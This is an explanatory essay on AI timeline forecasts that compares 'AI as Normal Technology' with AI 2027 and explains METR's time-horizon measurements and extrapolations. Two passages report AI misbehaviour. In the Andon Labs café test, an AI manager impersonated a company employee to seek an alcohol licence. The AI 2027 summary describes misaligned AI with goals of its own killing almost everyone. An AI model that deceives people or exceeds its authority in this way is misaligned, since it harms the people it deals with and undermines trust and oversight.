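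| Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, and people who lose a task to it can probably switch to another | The framework could still be useful if strong AGI came gradually | AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | It would mean that their view had failed | It is more likely than not to happen |
| AI may outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | People will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research |
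| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and even at the end of that year AI may fail at errands like booking a flight | Fixing such failures will probably take much longer than ten years | The fix will probably come within ten years, and plausibly within five |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Its effects will mostly follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies | Much more important AI will follow very quickly |

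The other six points are about policy. Both sides think that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They want more transparency and auditing, and they want governments to have enough expertise to follow the industry. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about what happens if alignment stays unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to help keep AI under control, while AI 2027 predicts that those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

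The second row of the table matters most for dates. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be normal, so they accept that barriers to adoption would not hold it back in the usual way. A system that learns as well as the best people could pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge as a new employee does, and help reorganise the firm. The dispute is then about whether a company can build such a system in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because they expect the system to need a long feedback loop with the real world.

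How long that loop takes depends on how much experience the AI needs. A reader of the Asterisk text asked whether it is really so unlikely that AI will learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If it can, the need for real-world feedback would hardly slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in their essay, writing that language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but that there may be no single breakthrough that extends this to every kind of task.

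The AI 2027 side has also replied at length in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses in the essay, beginning with slow diffusion and the "speed limits" on progress. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal. That seems right, since a gradual start fits both views. This is why the two groups could agree about so much of the period before 2029.

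The 50-year figure is the closest Narayanan and Kapoor come to giving a date. It rules out machines outperforming people in every occupation before about 2075, but AI could still outperform people at most tasks well before then. They expect AI to be able to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. In the same text, the three AI 2027 authors gave median years for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

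### Whether, how and when

Very few prominent sceptics think that machines will never match people. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, because they reject the usual comparison. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They also expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and checking it. On this view, AI could one day do everything in today's job descriptions without making human labour superfluous.

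Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain but doesn't think language models will get them there. He argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and that text leaves out most of how the physical world works. He favours "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next and what an action will lead to, and left Meta to found a company that builds them. His view makes early dates less likely only if a better method takes a long time to find. If somebody found one in 2028, human-level AI could still arrive soon.

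Doubts about how to reach AGI are compatible with an early forecast. At the start of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary and still gave roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade.

Ege Erdil disagrees mainly about timing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his reasons for caution included slow progress in agency and common sense, and Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around, and do well at things people find hard. Narayanan, also a sceptic, calls Moravec's paradox "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay included in *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's list of his and Kapoor's main essays.

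By November 2026, Erdil, who is on the cautious side of the debate, had a median date of 2040 for full automation, about 15 years earlier than the median less than two years before. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had already noted in 2025 that "long" timelines had become short. People who would once have said human-level AI was in the distant future were arguing that it would arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. Wiblin similarly argues that even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036, societies have very little time to prepare.

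In the essay "Broad timelines", the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to support a narrow range of dates, and that people should plan for both early and late arrival. This argument doesn't favor either side of the dispute, because someone with a wide spread of probability has to take both 2028 and 2050 seriously.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called AI agents "slop". He thought these systems, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer" and compared the change in the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

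Wiblin, who tells this story, attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Tens of thousands of other programmers reached similar conclusions that December. According to Wiblin, this happened because the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. Steady progress can therefore take agents from useless to useful within a few months.

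Karpathy's October forecast was about agents that could work like an employee or an intern, whereas his December reaction was about programming. Still, he was clearly surprised, and so were many others. Shortly before, sceptics had been arguing that agents would stay unreliable until someone solved continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) or made some other major advance. Wiblin could find no progress on any of these supposed obstacles, yet the agents got much better. That is a good reason to be less confident in arguments that AI can't do a job until researchers make a particular breakthrough.

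It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, written before Karpathy's October remarks, they warned readers not to become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or more sceptical of it because of a new breakthrough. Programming is also unusually easy to change. A computer can test code automatically, and many programmers can try a new tool the day it comes out without asking a regulator. AI's quick spread among programmers is therefore weak evidence about hospitals. But it shows that people in at least one highly paid profession can change how they work in weeks, and anyone who relies on the slow adoption of electricity as a precedent should take that into account. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the subject in June 2026, in an essay titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

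### Predicted limits and the results of 2026

One prediction in the Asterisk text has already failed in mathematics. Both sides expected that AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In May 2026, an OpenAI language model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ordinary written reasoning and no mathematical software. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

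A defender of the prediction could reply that a human shares the credit for the Riemann hypothesis, or that mathematics isn't science. The first reply doesn't apply to the unit distance result. The second has some merit, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments applies to medicine and economics but not to proofs. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only rearrange what people have already written.

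The pace of AI progress in mathematics surprised people who were following it closely. In July, Wiblin thought the unit distance result was ambiguous evidence about AGI, and was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. Four months later, the Riemann hypothesis had been resolved and Mowshowitz was describing new proofs as coming "fast and furious".

AI was much less successful at running small businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in realistic settings, put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000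 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people fail too, so losing money doesn't prove much. The odd decisions are better evidence that AI lacks something ordinary managers have. Unlike a proof, a business decision may take months to turn out well or badly, and nobody can check it automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Speed gives computers a decisive advantage in chess, but much of what decides an election is unpredictable, so they think skilled forecasters are already near the limit of what is possible. This prediction is more concrete than most, but it will be hard to grade because the human side can be a team with simple automated tools. The AI as Normal Technology guide adds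 that better AI may improve the human side too. If the team's tools ever include the best AI forecaster, the team can match it by copying its forecasts.

According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has named another test, saying his evaluation would change significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents may convince a programmer that this has happened, but the café's manager suggests that it hasn't. Narayanan evidently isn't persuaded, and made the case for normal technology again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

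His position has shifted in one respect, though. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also argued that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology. They admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as from recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. In August, the pair published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly end human work. But the argument now depends more than before on something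 AI can't do yet, and arguments of that kind did badly in 2026.

### Why it could still take until the 2030s

The first half of 2026 led Wiblin to expect AGI about a year sooner than before. Full automation of AI research seemed to Wiblin imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. But Wiblin also gave four reasons it could take until the mid-2030s, none of which depends on slow adoption.

Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It needs more than excellent programming. It might need the insight of the best researchers, or mediocre judgement might be enough if millions of copies work very fast.

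AI may also lack abilities that today's methods can't easily produce. Wiblin's candidates are learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations, and original insight. AI's mathematical results in late 2026 weaken the case that it lacks original insight. However, Wiblin specified sudden flashes of insight, and a proof can also come from patiently trying every approach.

The third reason concerns training. Much of the companies' recent progress comes from letting a model attempt a problem many times, checking the answers automatically, and reinforcing whatever worked. This suits code and mathematics, but it is unclear whether it also makes a model better at running a café or directing a research programme. If the companies know, they haven't published it. Wiblin would most like to see whether the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy tasks is closing, but no existing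 test can measure both on the same scale.

Finally, automating AI research might not speed it up much. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still have to run experiments on a limited number of chips. One researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, and yet AI as a whole has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Wiblin admits that better shared software is not the same as an automated workforce, which limits the comparison. Progress might only double in speed, or it might become 10 or 20 times faster. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how large the speedup would be.

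Wiblin adds that the supply of chips could slow progress after about 2030. AI companies have grown so quickly partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. By 2030 they will be using a huge share of what the world makes, and after that they can grow only as fast as total production. If this is right, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is highest in the next few years and then falls. A forecaster who accepted this argument could name 2028 as the most likely year and still put the median well into the 2030s.

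## METR's time horizon: how a measured trend becomes a date

People who expect AI to outperform humans within a few years often cite a graph that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published in March 2025 and has updated since. It shows the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a person. In 2019 the best model could do tasks of about two seconds, and by November 2026 the best could do tasks of about a working week. The graph doesn't show what task length would count as "most human tasks", so anyone who wants a date from it has to choose that length.

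### Timing people, then testing AI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

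METR then paid skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

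Each AI model tries each task about eight times, and an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on what people achieved. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

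The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when eˣ equals 4, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 0.86, that is a fifth of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's GPT-5 fits this pattern. When the model came out, tdo (2025) reported METR's original figures in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon.

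### Seven months, four months or three

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubled at regular intervals. They estimated the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

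In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times under the old and new sets:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

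On either set of tasks, the trend is faster if the calculation starts later. Changing the tasks also made the trend faster, even though the models were the same. It cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the newer GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The doubling time of "four months" that people now quote is therefore a rounded figure between 89 and 131 days. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. A horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

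METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

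Measurement is getting harder partly because the tasks are now too easy for the models. Most tasks behind the original graph took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Longer tests are slow and expensive to make. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and many of them would fail. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

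The other difficulty is that much important work has no answer a computer can check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

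A broader measure also shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks from a wide range of subjects, 40 by Wiblin's count, into a single scale for comparing models over time. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It has risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, though some other analyses show a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's rate of progress on the index has about doubled again since October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

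The index makes it less likely that the acceleration METR measured comes only from its choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about messy work, because benchmarks also consist of tasks that somebody can score. The index has no unit like hours, so a forecaster must decide what a given score means in practice before using it to predict a date.

### Working out a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the calculation is simple:

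months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

In July 2026, Wiblin put the horizon of the best models at roughly 12 to 24 hours, so 16 hours, or two working days, is a reasonable starting point. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times longer, so reaching it would take about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). That would take 28 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 49 months if it doubled every seven.

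Other targets give other dates. These all start from 16 hours in July 2026:

| Target | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2028 | August 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | December 2029 | July 2032 |

METR's data don't determine which row corresponds to "most tasks". Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon for their own forecast because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as they do. A one-year horizon would be an equally sensible choice. Their central estimate for reaching the one-month horizon was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

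Forecasters do change their targets. One milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but in April 2026, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the requirement to one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues list this as one of several reasons why his median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, which would bring the date forward by about six months in a plain extrapolation at four months per doubling. Their model is more complicated because it also assumes that AI will speed up AI research, as does the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

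The constant rate is an assumption too. Kwa and colleagues think that automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. An AI that always notices and repairs its own mistakes could in principle work on a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If models are moving towards that ability, each doubling should be easier than the last, and assuming a constant rate will give dates that are too late.

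More fundamentally, task length may be the wrong measure. A receptionist's day consists mostly of tasks that take a few minutes. A 16-hour horizon is far longer than any of them, yet it doesn't show that AI can do the job. Hardly anyone spends 2,000 hours alone on a single task with fixed instructions. Year-long projects involve colleagues, managers and changes of plan, and METR's original tasks included none of these. An AI could reach a one-year horizon on tasks like METR's and still be unable to do a year of somebody's job.

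### Tasks that a computer can check

The original graph covers only software and research tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) works best on tasks like these. AI may therefore improve much faster on them than on other work.

METR had partly anticipated this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't limited to the tidiest work. However, a computer had to be able to score every task, which excludes a lot of what people do at work.

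The horizon also varies widely within software. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the horizon was about 20 times METR's figure on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, but only a third to a half of that figure on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. If METR's figure is 12 hours, those horizons are 240 hours and 4 to 6 hours. The difference is five or six doublings, or about two years of progress at the fast rate.

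The likely explanation is that, when its work is easy to check, a model can write its own tests and keep fixing its program until it passes them, so bad decisions along the way do little harm. On other work, poor judgement often holds models back, and Redwood Research thinks their judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out long tasks. METR saw the same weakness in its June tests, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 therefore went beyond programming and included a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess (METR, 2026).

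### People who had never seen the code

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the software they worked on, whereas a company would normally give the job to someone who knows its code well. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were much worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

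The usual defence is that an error like this moves the date without changing the trend. If every horizon is really 18 times shorter, AI is 4.2 doublings further from any target, which adds 17 months at the fast rate and 29 at the slow one. These delays are significant, but they don't move a forecast from 2028 to 2060. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about errors of up to a factor of ten.

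Dividing by 18 is probably too large a correction for longer tasks. A newcomer might spend two hours learning the code before making a ten-minute repair, but on a month-long project they learn it only once and should be nearly as fast as anyone else after a week or two.

### Half the time, and never

A 50% success rate is far too low for an employer who wants AI to work unsupervised. METR reports it mainly because estimates are most precise near the middle of the curve. The 80% horizon has doubled about as quickly, every 204 days in the original study, so requiring 80% instead of 50% also mostly delays the date. A horizon one-fifth as long is 2.3 doublings behind, or about nine months at the fast rate.

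Many jobs need much more than 80% reliability. If the logistic curve held for a model with β of 0.86, its 95% horizon would be about 31 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 95% would take nearly five more doublings than at 50%. But this calculation extrapolates from the middle of the curve, and Kwa and colleagues say they don't have enough data to measure horizons at 95%.

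An average success rate of 50% also doesn't show which tasks a model fails sometimes and which it fails always. Wiblin describes a METR rule of thumb for tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of recognising success, it would complete about two thirds of the tasks, and a person would have to do the others.

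The next model may complete tasks that the current one can't. In June, Mythos 5 completed some that no public model tested by METR had managed before. Part of the progress on the graph comes from models completing tasks in the "never" group for the first time. This is good evidence that the remaining third isn't permanently out of reach, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to replace a whole team now.

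### Very few long tasks

The newest models' scores depend mostly on the longest tasks, which METR knows least about. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At the fast rate, the horizon takes about 15 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

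Cotra, who works at METR, doubted in March that colleagues could build enough similar tasks to keep up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* later offers a guess that the true horizon on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. The week-long horizon reported in November is lower, but the November set contained different tasks.

The trend is much more certain than any single point on it. If METR's tasks are too easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the slope hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various allowances for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by about five months at the fast rate. METR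 also leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, which could affect the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

Equal steps on the graph may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used AI's results on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

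AI crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect little gain in ability. But growth didn't slow afterwards. Nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the November figure of 3.6 months is almost the same.

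### What people say the graph shows

METR's own claims are fairly narrow. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is about one-month software tasks, not everything people can do in a month. They add that a time horizon always depends on the type of task and on the skill and knowledge of the people timed doing it. After testing Mythos 5, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

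Public accounts leave out most of these conditions. Aigazine described the growth in software task length as a "doubling time for capability", which sounds as if AI is getting twice as good at everything every four months. Faisal's headline, that AI "can now finish a week's worth of human work", omits the 50% success rate and the restriction to certain kinds of task, although the article later discusses the failures of judgement.

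The hours on METR's graph measure how long a task takes a person. Another common mistake is to read them as the time AI spends working. *The Autonomous Frontier* correctly explains that human time defines the length of a task, but then says METR asks "How long can the model keep working on its own?" A model may finish a five-hour task in a few minutes, or run all night without achieving anything that would take a person more than ten minutes.

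Careful commentators have also read too much into the graph. Wiblin admits that in earlier episodes he presented it as strong evidence that AI would soon take over AI research. But programming is only part of that research, and as AI does more of the programming, staff spend more of their time on other tasks. AI's ability at those tasks could lag behind by many years.

Some of the graph's critics now have data from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons and compares them with what OpenAI and Google have reported about tasks inside their own companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this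 is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is Naam's projection, not a METR measurement. If an 80% horizon is about a fifth of a 50% horizon, his figure implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that AI can't do at all. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible for AI whatever their length, AI's 80% horizon on that company's tasks is zero, however well it does on the others. Naam responds to a version of this objection, and to the suggestion that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

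Even if we take only a fifth of the 40-hour week to allow for the high projection, the remaining eight hours are 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If the gap stayed at that size, real work at OpenAI would be a little over five doublings behind the graph, or about 21 months at the fast rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and adding a fixed number of months to METR's trend will not give the right date.

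## AI 2027: a scenario's title and its authors' forecasts

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to use METR's trend. It is a story in which an invented American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

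In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's work on better algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. China then steals a copy of the company's AI, narrowing the US lead. By December, AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to work.

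The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, but their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by 2028 and Lifland by 2031. They also never expected all the details to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Lifland says the goals that AI develops in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

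### How the story got its date

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. He thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, that companies had done little to train it on those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but the scenario's dates did not change. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

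*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports the scenario with numerical forecasts of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human research engineer, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. This is a much higher standard than coding as well as a person.

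They used two methods. One extends METR's trend until AI reaches the time horizon that the job seems to require. The other starts from the predicted date when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, and adds time for the differences between a benchmark and a real job, such as huge codebases and projects without automatic feedback. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028. He didn't fully trust them and put his overall median at 2030, with at least a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

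Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch answered the same question, and their combined median was 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that they added about a year to their model's date, mainly because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or have other priorities.

A critic argues in *Comments on AI 2027* that forecasting by adding up the gaps between a benchmark and a job has a bad record, because people aren't very good at guessing what a task requires and discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. One of *AI 2027*'s authors replied that with earlier benchmarks it was clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding, but agreed that the history was a reason for caution, since people once thought AI would need general intelligence to play chess well.

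### When each doubling is quicker than the last

METR's own extrapolation assumes that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Lifland gave this a 45% chance in April 2025. He gave another 45% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the last 10% to a trend that slows down. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes less than two. Even an endless series of such doublings takes a finite time:

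4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table below uses only the starting figures from Lifland's model: an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| 80% horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2028 | July 2027 |
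| Ten working years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 working years | November 2033 | August 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He guessed this high because he thought METR's tasks might be much easier than real work, in which case AI would need a horizon of years on them to handle a six-month project inside a company. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 delays the forecast by 31 months on the steady trend but only four on the accelerating trend.

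If the trend is accelerating, the date therefore depends less on how long a horizon AI needs and more on the rate of acceleration, which nobody can measure well. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032 instead of December 2028. At 1%, it would take until 2062.

The main argument for acceleration is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Lifland adds that an AI able to do a hundred-year project would already have almost all the skills for a 500-year one, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated skills. This persuaded him to raise the chance of acceleration to 90% in the group's next model.

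Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo was inclined to attribute this to companies' recent, large increase in reinforcement learning, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too. Companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. Lifland and Jurkovic also concede in a footnote that, under METR's definition, the horizon may never become infinite. METR counts how often AI succeeds, whether or not people would do better, and AI may always fail more often on longer tasks.

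Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study, thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the rate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa notes that the group's later model has 33 parameters, and that changing only the acceleration parameter can move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's own model has eight parameters, doesn't use time horizons and assumes no such acceleration, yet it still has AI automating more than 99% of AI research in 2032. Most of its parameters are educated guesses too, and Kwa built it in about 15 hours, but it is decent evidence that a forecaster can arrive at the early 2030s without assuming that the time horizon accelerates.

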